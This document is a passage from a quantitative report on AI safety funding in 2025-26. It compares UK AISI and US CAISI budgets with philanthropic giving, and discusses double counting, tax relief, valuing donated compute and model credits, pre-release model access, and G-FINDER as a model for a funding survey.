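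Only two amounts are public. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's grant as $7.5m, or about £5.6m. The Canadian money is worth up to about £0.5m, assuming Davidson meant Canadian dollars.

| Source | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m | Company |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | up to £0.5m | Public |
| Rest of the money at launch | about £14.5m | Unknown mix |
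| Rest of the money added by February 2026 | about £6.4m | Unknown mix |
| **Total** | **£27m** | |

So 77% of the fund has no published split, and public money could in theory be anywhere from 2% to 79% of the total. The low end is very unlikely because AISI, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA were all founding backers, but no document rules it out. The table covers only cash and leaves out cloud computing credits, which Davidson puts at up to £5m.

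OpenAI wrote that Renaissance Philanthropy was helping to administer its grant. Renaissance may be on the list for that reason, or because it gave its own money. If it reports OpenAI's grant among the funds it handles, the same £5.6m could appear in OpenAI's announcement, Renaissance's total and the Alignment Project's total. Some of it might appear a fourth time in the accounts of a grantee such as LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

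The £20.9m with no published split (about $28m) would equal 5% of Manifund's $566m for philanthropy, but 29% of the $98m for the two government institutes, if all of it fell in one year. The safest approach is to count AISI's budget once, leave out the Alignment Project's total, and add only contributions with a known source and amount. This may miss some money from the other public bodies, but counting the full £27m as public would include at least £5.6m from a company. AISI presumably has a list of contributions, and publishing it would show how the £20.9m is split.

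Manifund's column may already include some of the Alignment Project's philanthropic money. The bulletin's row for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is an estimate of all that fund's giving, so it would include a 2025 contribution to the project. The Schmidt Sciences row covers one $10m programme and probably excludes Schmidt Sciences' contribution to the project.

### NSF's safety programme and other regrants

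The United States also has a public grant programme with private money in it. NSF planned to spend $20m on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, $10m in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024, on methods for making AI systems safe with a high level of confidence. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to NSF for the programme, and NSF would regrant that money to research projects.

If the $5m was part of the $20m, taxpayers provided $15m and philanthropy $5m. Adding NSF's $20m to the $5m in Open Philanthropy's grant list would then overstate the programme by a quarter. If the donation came on top of NSF's own $20m, the correct total would be $25m. NSF did not specify which in its call for proposals, although it gave $20m as the total investment.

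NSF's publicity makes the private share easy to miss. NSF announced the first awards as a $10.9m investment by NSF and named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. If half of the $5m went to those awards, about 23% of the "NSF investment" was philanthropic. The two partners should not count as separate sources, because Good Ventures funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking.

NSF made the award decisions in this programme, though the private partners could observe the review and read unattributed comments. A comparison of who pays should still credit the $5m to philanthropy, but a study of who decides what safety researchers work on could reasonably credit all $20m to NSF.

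Money can also be counted twice between two philanthropic organisations in Manifund's column. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund's platform, so the same dollar can appear in both rows. The overlap is small for 2025. Even if all of Manifund's $6m and the Long-Term Future Fund's $1.2m came from funders in other rows, removing both would lower the $566m by only 1.3%.

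The overlap could grow in 2026. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, which has started making its own grants, with about $4m expected for the year. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that expects to give $20m, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. With Manifund's expected $6m included, up to $30m could be counted twice. The fix is to keep the original funder's row and subtract whatever it gave to the others, if the grant lists are detailed enough to show it.

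### Whether a company's gift is philanthropic

OpenAI's £5.6m looks like philanthropy in several ways. It pays for independent research, and OpenAI wrote that it would not influence how the Alignment Project chooses projects. The money lets the fund support more already vetted projects. It is probably a transfer in the OECD's terms, meaning the funder gets no goods or services in return and no significant rights to the results.

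But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the research, because it sells the kind of systems the research is meant to make safer. It also has a working relationship with AISI, which runs the fund and tests the leading companies' models. A gift from Schmidt Sciences raises neither issue in the same way. The OECD classifies external funds by the sector they come from, whatever the motive, and would put OpenAI's grant under business.

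That rule is also better for AI safety, because judging motives would mean guessing. Gifts from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services should go on a separate line for company money, outside both the public and the philanthropic totals. A reader who considers them philanthropic can add them back. Merging them with foundation grants would hide how much of the field's outside funding comes from the companies whose products the field studies.

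The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify. It meets the OECD's definition of a nonprofit, which cannot be a source of profit for those who set it up, control it or finance it. Its wealth comes from OpenAI shares, but Moskovitz's came from Facebook and Tallinn's from Skype, and their grants are not usually called corporate. However, the amount the Foundation can give rises and falls with OpenAI's value, and an OpenAI co-founder leads its programme that funds AI safety.

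On balance, the Foundation's grants belong in the philanthropic total, in a row of their own. The OECD puts nonprofits in the business sector when associations of businesses create and run them to promote their members' activities. By analogy, the Foundation's grants should move to the company line if they turn out mainly to promote OpenAI. This choice doesn't affect the 2025 totals, because Manifund counted no AI safety grants from the Foundation that year. It could move $250m in 2026, so a comparison for that year should give the philanthropic total with and without the Foundation's grants.

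### Tax relief on donations

Donors to METR can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. At an assumed tax rate of 35%, a $1m gift costs the donor $650,000 and the government $350,000 in lost revenue. That $350,000 might count as public spending on AI safety.

If tax relief counted as public spending, and every dollar of the $566m had attracted relief at 35%, $198m would move to the public side. Philanthropy's lead over the two government institutes would fall from 5.8:1 to about 1.2:1. This is an extreme case, because some donors cannot deduct everything they give and others give through organisations that do not qualify. Gifts through Coefficient may take several legal routes, with different tax treatment. The relief may also belong to an earlier year, because someone who puts money into a foundation usually claims the deduction then, even if the foundation makes its grants much later.

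The OECD accepts that tax relief for research is public support, but excludes it from government funding totals and recommends measuring it separately. Its rule is mainly about companies that do research, but the same reasoning applies to donors. Outsiders cannot see donors' tax returns, and the government does not choose the work. A donor who gave the same sum to an art museum would usually get the same relief, so the lost revenue results from a general policy on charity, not a government decision to support AI safety. The full $1m should therefore count as philanthropic, with any estimate of tax relief in a note beside the totals.

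## Valuing donated compute and model access

Companies support AI safety research with computing as well as money. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have promised computing or model access to British projects since July 2025, and each announcement gives the gift's value in pounds or dollars. These amounts are not comparable with cash grants until an analyst decides how to value the gifts.

### Four values for one credit

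A computing credit lets its holder use a company's machines or AI models without paying, up to a set amount. It can have four different values:

1. **List price:** the company's published price for the same use.
2. **Large buyer's price:** what a bulk customer would pay after discounts.
3. **Donor's cost:** what the company gives up by supplying the computing. If it has spare machines, this is little more than electricity. If its machines are full, it is the income from a customer it had to turn away.
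4. **Recipient's value:** the most that the recipient would have paid in cash.

The credits that a cloud company offered Birch, the invented research group, have a list price of 500,000 and expire after a year. Birch uses 300,000 worth and lets the rest expire. Suppose large buyers get 40% off and supplying the computing costs the company 25% of the list price. Birch would have paid 120,000 for the computing it used and nothing for the rest.

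| Valuation | If Birch had used every credit | What Birch actually used |
|---|---|---|
| List price | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Large buyer's price | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Donor's cost | 125,000 | 75,000 |
| Recipient's value | 120,000 | 120,000 |

The same gift can be valued at anywhere from 75,000 to 500,000. An announcement usually gives the higher figure because nobody knows yet how much Birch will use. The expired credits cost the company nothing unless it kept machines free for Birch.

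The donor's cost measures what the company gave up, and the recipient's value measures how much cash the gift replaced. For comparing funding, the best general measure is the price large buyers pay for the credits used (180,000 here), because it is close to what a big funder would have paid for the same computing and an analyst can check it against real quotes.

### Amazon's credits and the words "up to"

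The Alignment Project offers its grantees cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. The UK government's July 2025 launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, valued the credits at up to £5m. The government's application page, *The Alignment Project*, lists computing separately from funding, so the credits appear to be in addition to the cash.

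Neither document gives a price basis or an expiry date. If the ratios from the Birch example applied, the credits researchers used would be worth £1.8m at a large buyer's price and would cost Amazon £0.75m. Researchers' needs also vary, because the project supports fields from cognitive science to learning theory, and someone proving theorems may need hardly any cloud computing.

Amazon promised up to £5m of credits, so it could supply £1m and still keep its promise. Adding the fund's £27m in cash, whose sources are only partly public, gives a total of between £27m and £32m. The higher figure is right only if researchers use every credit and list price is the right measure of the credits' value.

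### The biosecurity lab's £200m

The choice of valuation matters much more for the UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, because the companies' headline contribution is twice the government's £100m. HM Treasury describes the companies' share as up to £200m in "AI model credits", but the Cabinet Office gives a more mixed breakdown:

- OpenAI will provide £100m in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models.
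- Anthropic will provide up to £100m in model credits, model access and technical support.

Some of Anthropic's amount may be staff time or access, but there is no published split. In this version, "up to" applies only to Anthropic's half, so read literally, the companies have promised between £100m and £200m. The Cabinet Office adds the public money to reach "up to £300mn". Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share is not cash and that the £100m of public money has no stated period.

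If the whole £200m consisted of credits and the Birch ratios applied, the public share of the lab's resources would range from a third to more than three-quarters:

| Valuation of the companies' share | Companies | Government | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | £200m | £100m | 33% |
| Large buyer's price of credits used | £72m | £100m | 58% |
| Donors' cost of credits used | £30m | £100m | 77% |

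The access is probably worth well below £200m to the recipient too. A lab with £100m in cash could not have bought £200m of model use, and it also has to pay its scientists.

Model credits are harder to value than ordinary cloud credits. Several cloud companies rent out similar chips, so a buyer can compare prices, but each AI company sets the price of its own models. If OpenAI halved its prices, its £100m in credits would pay for twice as much use, but the headline figure would stay the same.

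Most of the lab's work is general biosecurity, so its credits belong with the public £100m on the separate line for related security spending.

### Nvidia's computing and Berkeley's cash

A gift from the chipmaker Nvidia fits the definition of AI safety better. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British academic labs computing worth $50m a year for five years, for research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). At face value, the yearly amount is more than half of AISI's $88m.

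Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reports that researchers will get the computing power through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain. This makes Nvidia's own cost hard to estimate. The gift could cost Nvidia nearly $50m a year in cash if it pays those partners their normal rates, but much less if the partners supply spare capacity as part of a wider deal.

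Cash grants for computing avoid most of these problems. In May 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, to buy computing for AI safety research, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. The donor gives up the full amount, and the lab can compare suppliers and bargain over prices.

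The Berkeley grant therefore belongs in the main cash total, at about $863,000 a year. It is still less flexible than general support, because the lab presumably can't use it to pay students. If a cloud company had given the same amount in credits, the company's cost would be about $388,000 under the Birch ratios.

### AISI's share of public computing

AISI's website lists "priority access" to more than £1.5bn of public computing, but AISI shares those machines and programmes with universities, companies and other public bodies. Adding their full value to AISI's spending would therefore overstate public funding. In the first comparison, it would raise the public total from $98m to about $2.1bn, nearly four times the philanthropic total.

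A fairer estimate uses AISI's share of the hours:

AISI's share of the yearly cost = (hours AISI used ÷ hours all users used) × yearly cost of the machine

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to SETsquared (2025). Running all of them for a year would give about 47.7 million chip-hours. Suppose the machine cost £200m to build, lasts five years and costs £20m a year to run. Its yearly cost would then be £60m. This figure depends on the assumed lifetime, and DSIT uses anything from 2 to 20 years for computer equipment in its accounts.

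AISI's website doesn't list its compute hours, but awards to other users indicate the scale. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers projects 50,000 to 1.4 million hours on Isambard-AI, but no funding.

| AISI's use (assumed) | Share of the machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million hours | 2.9% | £1.8m |
| 4.8 million hours | 10% | £6m |
| 11.9 million hours | 25% | £15m |

These figures assume the machine is always in use. If users fill only 80% of its hours, the same use costs a quarter more, because the hours used must also cover the cost of the idle ones. But even the £15m in the last row is only 1% of £1.5bn.

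The usage data very probably exist. Isambard's user documentation makes project leaders responsible for using their awarded hours within the project's time limit, and refers them to a guide on accounting for those hours. The parliamentary question about AISI's actual spending could also cover its computing hours.

Priority access also lets AISI start urgent work when other users would have to wait, a benefit that counting hours does not capture. But the headline value is a poor guide to that benefit. DSIT has committed £1bn to expand the public AI computing network twentyfold, which could greatly increase the value of the compute AISI can access even if AISI ran no extra tests.

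Taxpayers paid for the machines, so AISI's share of this computing is a public contribution. It should be listed as public in-kind support unless AISI already pays for its hours from its own budget.

### Access to models before release

AISI and US CAISI also have agreements with AI companies to test some models before public release, which is access that no researcher can buy. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

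Evaluators with access to a model before release can find weaknesses while the company still has a chance to fix them or delay the model. A university team with enough credits can run many of the same tests after release, but by then criminals may be using any weakness it finds. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's testing before release with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI says on its website that its work with companies also gives it "privileged access" to how they develop models, which helps it advise them on safety decisions.

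There are three obvious ways to value pre-release access to a model, and none works well. The price of the same use after release leaves out the value of having access early. The company's cost in staff time and delay is a better measure of what it gives up, but companies do not publish it. Replacing the access would require building a comparable model, which could cost many times AISI's budget. An analyst could justify a very wide range of figures by choosing among these methods.

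Events in autumn 2026 gave a practical reason to keep access out of the total. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 that September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US officials had checked them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

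The US government dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. At £60m a year, AISI would have spent about £2.8m in that time, whether or not it had access to the models. A spending total that included a price for access would have fallen and then risen again, although nobody's spending had changed.

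AISI could lose this access again because it has no legal power to make companies share their models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A useful description beside the total would therefore cover how many models a body tested before release, how long it had with them, whether it had any legal right to them and whether access ever stopped. AISI's entry could record its agreements with the major developers, its lack of a legal right to the models and the 17-day gap in access.

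### What accounts record

Britain's accounting rules for charities, the Charities SORP, already cover gifts of this kind in Module 6, which deals with donated goods, facilities and services. A charity normally records donated facilities and services at their value to the charity, which is what it would pay on the open market for something equally useful. This is close to the recipient's value in the Birch example.

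A charity that uses such a gift immediately records its value as both income and an expense, according to *Income recognition*, a guide by the accountancy firm RSM that applies the rule to rent-free space. A charity's reported spending can therefore include donated computing. Anyone who counts spending by performer from these accounts would need to subtract the value of that computing before adding a separate in-kind line, to avoid counting it twice.

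A charity would not immediately record a promise of up to £100m as £100m of income. VODG, an association of disability charities, sets out three tests for recording income under the 2019 rules: the charity must control the benefit, be more likely than not to receive it, and be able to measure it reliably. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that conditions on a gift can also limit what a charity records. Most of an open-ended pledge of credits would probably fail at least one of the three tests at first.

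The current edition of the rules covers accounting periods that start on or after 1 January 2026, according to the UK government's *Shift to more proportionate accounting regime for UK charities*. The biosecurity lab will be an independent nonprofit, and if it registers as a charity, its accounts should eventually give a better estimate of the credits' value than the announcement does.

Nonprofits that follow standard US accounting rules record donated goods and the free use of facilities at fair value, roughly the price in an ordinary sale. They record donated services only if the services create or improve an asset, or need specialist skills that the nonprofit would otherwise have had to buy. A 2020 rule change requires them to show these gifts separately from cash donations and explain how they valued them.

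The IRS tells US nonprofits to leave donated services and the free use of equipment or facilities out of the contributions they report on their tax filings. This rule probably covers free computing, so figures from those filings, such as METR's $8.2m of spending, may exclude it.

Government budgets mostly leave out donated compute and model access, because they set limits on spending. DSIT's accounts for 2025-26 have no budget line for donated services, and their section on gifts above £300,000 covers gifts that the department gave. However, the accounts include £2m for auditors as a non-cash cost, which shows that a department can record the value of a service without paying cash for it. In the United States, NIST's itemised request for US CAISI also has no line for free model access.

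### A separate in-kind line

A comparison should put donated computing on its own line, divided by who gave it, and state how the analyst valued it. This is close to the US accounting rule, and it lets a reader who prefers another method recalculate the figure. The contributions covered so far would go in as follows:

| Contribution | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon credits | Company | £0 to £5m at face value, until usage data are available |
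| Nvidia computing | Company | Up to $50m a year at face value |
| Credits for the biosecurity lab | Companies | Up to £200m at face value, on the related security line |
| AISI's public computing | Public | AISI's share of the cost by hours, currently unknown |
| Model access before release | Companies | Description only |

Supporters of the government institutes could reasonably object that a cash total understates what governments contribute. On that measure, AISI looks the same as any other organisation with £60m a year, but it can get access to models that a foundation's grantees may not, and it can use public supercomputers without paying to build one.

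Taxpayers pay for the computing hours AISI uses, but the public spending figure leaves out their cost. If AISI used a tenth of Isambard-AI, the assumed cost would be £6m, or 10% of AISI's budget. Publishing the hours would make it possible to correct the figure. Until then, a comparison should state that the public figure is too low by an unknown amount.

The objection is weaker for early access, because companies provide it. The government contributes the authority and security expertise that make companies more willing to share their models. Pricing the access and adding it to the public total would count a company's gift as taxpayers' money. A donor deciding between AISI and a nonprofit should still give early access a lot of weight, since it may allow tests that no grant could buy. The donor can learn about that access from the description beside the total. Nonprofits that get early access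 should have the same kind of description.

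## A worked comparison of public and philanthropic spending

In 2025, philanthropic funders spent about $468m on AI safety and the two government institutes spent about $96m, a ratio of 4.9 to 1. These are central estimates under the wide scope rule, which covers governance, training, and research on present-day harms as well as technical work. Other defensible assumptions give ratios between 2.5 to 1 and 8.1 to 1.

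### The assumptions

The starting figures are the ones in the first comparison: £66m for AISI, $10m for US CAISI and $566m for philanthropy. The central estimate changes them using these assumptions:

1. UK 2025-26 and US fiscal 2025 stand in for calendar 2025.
2. A pound is worth $1.34, the October 2026 rate. An average for 2025-26 would be slightly better.
3. Half of the $85m from Coefficient's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund fits the wide rule.
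4. AI safety received 80% of Longview's $60m, and nuclear weapons work received the rest. This is a guess, as there is no published split.
5. AI work made up 86% of SFF's $35m. All the other money in Manifund's table fits the wide rule.
6. The Astralis Foundation's $30m covers 18 months that include all of 2025, spent evenly.
7. Coefficient's grants last two years, with half the money counted in each. Other funders' grants last one year.
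8. US CAISI had the same share of NIST's AI programme in fiscal 2025 as in fiscal 2026, which was $11m out of $56m.
9. AISI spent exactly what DSIT planned.
10. The funders' 109 staff cost $300,000 each. The staff count dates from 2026, so this is probably a little high for 2025.
11. Half of the $7.2m given by Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund came from other funders in the table.

### The running total

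| After each step | Public | Philanthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $98m | $566m | 5.8 |
| 1. Scope | $98m | $544m | 5.5 |
| 2. Period | $98m | $439m | 4.5 |
| 3. Cost basis and source | $96m | $468m | 4.9 |
| 4. In-kind value | $96m | $468m | 4.9 |
| 5. Total | **$96m** | **$468m** | **4.9** |

The scope step removes about $59m from Coefficient, Longview and SFF. It also adds $37m from two funders missing from Manifund's column, the Future of Life Institute ($7m) and Astralis ($30m), so the total falls by only 4%.

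The period step has the largest effect. Spreading Coefficient's grants over two years lowers its figure from $367m to $271m, and converting Astralis's 18-month figure to 12 months removes another $10m. The public total doesn't change, because both institutes' figures already cover one year. US CAISI has no separate figure for fiscal 2025, but its assumed share of NIST's $51m AI programme comes to $10m, the same as the starting figure.

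In the third step, the US CAISI figure falls to $7.5m, because NIST legally committed only $38.2m of that $51m. AISI's budget already includes staff costs, so this step also adds the funders' staff costs, which raises the philanthropic total by $33m. Removing money that may have been counted twice takes off about $4m.

The comparison lists donated computing separately. For 2025, it consists of up to £5m of Amazon credits for the Alignment Project and AISI's share of public supercomputing, which is unknown.

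### Low, central and high values

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | $74m | $88m | $88m |
| US CAISI, or all NIST AI work in the high case | $7.5m | $7.5m | $38m |
| **Public total** | **$81m** | **$96m** | **$127m** |
| Coefficient Giving | $186m | $271m | $436m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $36m | $48m | $60m |
| SFF | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | $15m | $30m | $30m |
| Smaller funders in Manifund's table | $25m | $29m | $32m |
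| Future of Life Institute and Astralis | $7m | $27m | $27m |
| Funders' staff | $22m | $33m | $44m |
| **Philanthropic total** | **$321m** | **$468m** | **$659m** |

Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their rows because of rounding.

The low value for AISI assumes that AISI underspent its plan by 17%, as ARIA did that year. Coefficient's low value leaves out the Opportunities fund and assumes that grants last three years and that awards in 2023 were half their 2024 level. Its high value counts every grant in full in the year of award, and replaces the larger fund's listed $324m with the $351m that Coefficient says it committed. The other low values assume that AI safety received 60% of Longview's money and half of Macroscopic's, that all of the possible overlap is real, and that Astralis gave nothing in 2025. Staff cost $200,000 each in the low case and $400,000 in the high case.

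Dividing the low philanthropic total by the high public total gives 2.5, and dividing the high philanthropic total by the low public total gives 8.1. Both extremes are unlikely, because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The core rule covers only technical work against extreme harm. Technical research made up about 30% of Coefficient's commitments to safety, security and field-building in 2024 ($50m out of $168m). If the same share applied to all philanthropic spending in 2025, the philanthropic core total would be about $139m. Both institutes' budgets count as core, so philanthropy's lead falls to about 1.5 to 1. This ratio is much less certain than the ratio under the wide rule because the 30% comes from one funder in one year.

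### Two opposite ratios

Published figures can also support much more extreme conclusions. If someone adds the whole £415m UK security package of October 2026 to NIST's $55m, the total is about $611m. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin put philanthropy in 2025 at $550m, so governments would appear to be ahead by 1.1 to 1.

Correcting the public figure one step at a time shows where this result comes from.

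| Correction | Public | Philanthropy's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | $611m | 0.9 to 1 |
| Count only AISI's £120m from the package | $216m | 2.5 to 1 |
| Count US CAISI's $10m instead of NIST's $55m | $171m | 3.2 to 1 |
| Spread the £120m over three years | $64m | 8.6 to 1 |
| Add AISI's existing £60m a year | $144m | 3.8 to 1 |

The main error is counting the whole security package as AI safety. The comparison also matches a sum that probably covers several years with a single year of giving. The last correction, adding AISI's ordinary budget, is easy to miss because a total based on the announcement leaves it out. Even the corrected row compares public money for 2027-28 with philanthropic money for 2025.

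Someone else might compare AISI's planned £60m for 2026-27 and US CAISI's $10m, about $90m in all, with Manifund's forecasts for 2026, which total about $1.8bn. Philanthropy would then appear to be ahead by 20 to 1.

The years match better here, but the comparison sets budgets against forecasts. The two sides also follow different scope rules, since the forecasts for Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation may include work that isn't AI safety. A deliberately cautious estimate would keep Coefficient at its 2025 level of $409m, count only Longview's first half-year and leave out the OpenAI Foundation. This would reduce the total to $784m and the ratio to 8.7 to 1. The estimate is cautious because Coefficient is almost certainly giving more in 2026 than in 2025.

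The two ratios differ by a factor of 22, and the public figure accounts for more of that difference than the philanthropic one. Between the two comparisons, the public figure shrinks by a factor of 6.8, while the philanthropic figure grows by a factor of 3.3. Anyone checking such a ratio should therefore probably start with the public figure, even though philanthropic records are less formal.

### The adjustments in order of size

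Each row below changes one thing in the central comparison and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | New ratio | Effect on 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Use Manifund's 2026 forecasts for philanthropy | 18.8 | × 3.8 |
| Enter AISI's four-year £240m as one year | 1.4 | ÷ 3.4 |
| Use the core rule instead of the wide one | 1.5 | ÷ 3.4 |
| Add a third of the other £295m in the UK security package | 2.1 | ÷ 2.4 |
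| Add other public programmes that have a figure | 3.3 | ÷ 1.5 |
| Count all of NIST's AI work | 3.7 | ÷ 1.3 |
| Add £15m for AISI's supercomputer use | 4.0 | ÷ 1.2 |
| Count Coefficient's grants in full at award | 5.9 | × 1.2 |
| Assume AISI underspent by 17% | 5.8 | × 1.2 |
| Leave out the funders' staff | 4.5 | ÷ 1.1 |
| Assume a pound worth 5% more | 4.7 | ÷ 1.05 |
| Ignore money that appears twice | 4.9 | × 1.01 |

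The first two changes are mistakes in a comparison for 2025, and a reader can catch them by checking dates. The core rule, however, is a legitimate choice with an equally large effect, so two competent analysts could publish 4.9 and 1.5 for the same year without either making an error. Exchange rates and overlapping grants matter so little that an analyst short of time can leave them until last.

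### Public programmes outside the table

Besides AISI and US CAISI, public bodies that pay for AI safety include the UK's ARIA, NSF in the United States, defence research agencies, the EU AI Office (which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models), and institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore, India and elsewhere.

ARIA has the best figure. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) gives audited spending of £14.6m on a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI, up from £2.3m the year before. That excludes general running costs, which were 18.5% of ARIA's research spending. Adding 18.5% brings the total to £17.2m, or about $23m.

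The same accounts show that ARIA signed new agreements worth £221m that year but spent £128m on research, so the choice of measure makes a large difference for a public funder. Counting ARIA's agreements would be like counting Coefficient's grants when they are awarded.

The other figures are weaker. A personal website, veda.ng, gives a figure of S$10m a year for Singapore. It identifies only one relevant budget line for India, ₹20.46 crore (204.6 million rupees) for "Safe & Trusted AI", and no clear one for Japan. An estimate posted with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts NSF's yearly safety spending at $5m.

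| Programme | Yearly amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Mathematics for Safe AI | $23m | Audited spending plus estimated running costs |
| Singapore's institute | $7.7m | Secondary source, at S$1.30 to the dollar |
| Canada's institute | $7m | Even split of a five-year budget |
| NSF | $5m | Informal estimate for an earlier year |
| India's institute | $2.4m | One budget line with an unclear period, at ₹85 to the dollar |
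| **Total** | **$45m** | |

These programmes raise the public total to $141m and reduce philanthropy's lead to 3.3 to 1, so philanthropy is still ahead under the wide rule.

The EU AI Office could be larger than all five. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research Allocation Model* puts its budget at €40m to €80m, but the same table puts the US institute's at $50m to $100m, while NIST's own figure is $11m. The EU estimate is therefore reliable enough only for a stress test. Even at €80m, or about $92m at $1.15 to the euro, philanthropic spending would still be ahead by 2 to 1. Much of the EU money would pay for enforcing regulation, which the wide rule does not clearly include.

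Governments would need another $372m beyond the two institutes to match philanthropy's central total, and the five programmes supply an eighth of that. The rest is most likely to be in a big research agency with no separate budget line for safety. NSF's budget for fiscal 2026 is $8.75bn, according to Federal Budget IQ, so about 4% of it would close the gap. That share is more plausible than it sounds because the wide rule includes research on bias. Defence agencies could also be spending similar amounts on safety.

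Under the core rule, the five programmes do change the answer. Public spending would be $141m, about level with philanthropy's $139m, and the 30% share is uncertain enough that either governments or philanthropists could be spending more on technical safety research.

### G-FINDER as a model

Global health researchers have already dealt with most of these problems. G-FINDER is an annual survey of spending on new drugs, vaccines and other products for neglected diseases, such as malaria and tuberculosis, and covers every year since 2007. The think tank Impact Global Health, formerly Policy Cures Research, runs the survey and sends it to more than 900 public, private and philanthropic organisations in about 60 countries, according to its *Introduction to the G-FINDER project*.

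G-FINDER sets its scope using a published three-stage filter and an advisory committee of outside experts. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) explains that the filter applies to products as well as diseases, so work on a disease can count for one product and not another. For example, G-FINDER excludes dengue vaccines because companies have commercial reasons to develop them. It also excludes advocacy, general capacity building and routine disease surveillance. An AI safety survey with the same approach would be closer to the core rule than to the wide one, and would exclude much of what Coefficient funds.

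Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER* describes how the data collection works:

1. Each funder lists its grants one by one, with the recipient, purpose, amount and an identification number.
2. It reports money it has paid out, not money it has promised, for the financial year that overlaps most with the previous calendar year.
3. Recipients report what they received. Software matches the two sets of reports, and staff ask both organisations about any discrepancy.
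4. For very large funders, such as the US National Institutes of Health, staff take the grants from public databases instead.
5. Analysts convert everything to US dollars at the average exchange rate for the year, and adjust for inflation.

Companies don't make grants for their own research, so they report the number of staff, their salaries and the direct costs of each project on a different form. This form would also suit AISI and US CAISI, because most of their work is in-house.

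G-FINDER offers two views of money that passes through intermediary organisations, as Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows* explains. The direct view counts what funders give to an intermediary and ignores what the intermediary passes on. The indirect view does the reverse. For Lightcone Commons, the direct view would show the money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, and the indirect view would show the projects that received it. The indirect totals are too low because some intermediaries report few or none of their own grants.

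The survey leaves out in-kind gifts because it is hard to value them and to tell how much of each gift went to the diseases in scope. This keeps uncertain estimates out of the totals. But in-kind support is probably a larger share of support for AI safety, where researchers need a lot of computing, so reporting it on a separate line is better than leaving it out.

If a funder can't say which disease a grant was for, Impact Global Health records it as unspecified or as core funding rather than guessing how to split it. An AI safety survey could treat FAR.AI's $28.7m grant the same way. Impact Global Health also publishes "participation-adjusted" figures, which compare only organisations that answered in both years, so that a funder's first answer isn't mistaken for an increase in spending. Manifund's column would show a false increase of this kind if a later edition filled in the blank for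 Astralis.

Governments provided 63% of the world's funding for neglected disease research in 2023, the lowest share on record, according to Impact Global Health. Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* reports that total funding was $3.7bn, down from $4.7bn in 2018. A similar fall in AI safety funding would be very hard to detect, because changing the definition of what counts can move the total by more than 20%.

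G-FINDER has weaknesses too. Some organisations never answer the survey, and money can reach researchers a year or more before they spend it. The Gates Foundation pays for the survey and is one of the funders it covers, and Open Philanthropy has given the survey's organisers core funding. An AI safety version would probably depend on Coefficient in a similar way, so it would need published rules and recipients' reports to check the funder's own figures. It would be far smaller than G-FINDER, though, because a few dozen organisations would cover most of the money in the tables above.

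### Auditing a published comparison

One of the main conclusions of *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, is that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". This conflicts with the central estimate. Six questions help to test a claim like this.

| Question | What the takeaway offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it look beyond one or two public bodies? | Six public sources, including ARIA and NSF, but not the US institute | Mostly good |
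| Does it keep investments apart from grants? | A separate figure of $268m for venture capital in safety start-ups | Good |
| Does one scope rule cover both sides? | No rule | Poor |
| Do both sides use the same period and cost basis? | An approximate date, with no yearly totals | Poor |
| Does shared money count only once? | NSF counts as government money, although Open Philanthropy gave $5m to its safety programme | Doubtful |
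| Can a reader redo the sum? | No total for either side | Poor |

The analysis has a better list of public funders than the first comparison here. Separating venture capital is also right, because investors expect their money back. But its grant data may be incomplete. It puts grants for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, at roughly $1m, while the research group Timaeus alone received $1.6m from Open Philanthropy for work that is at least closely related.

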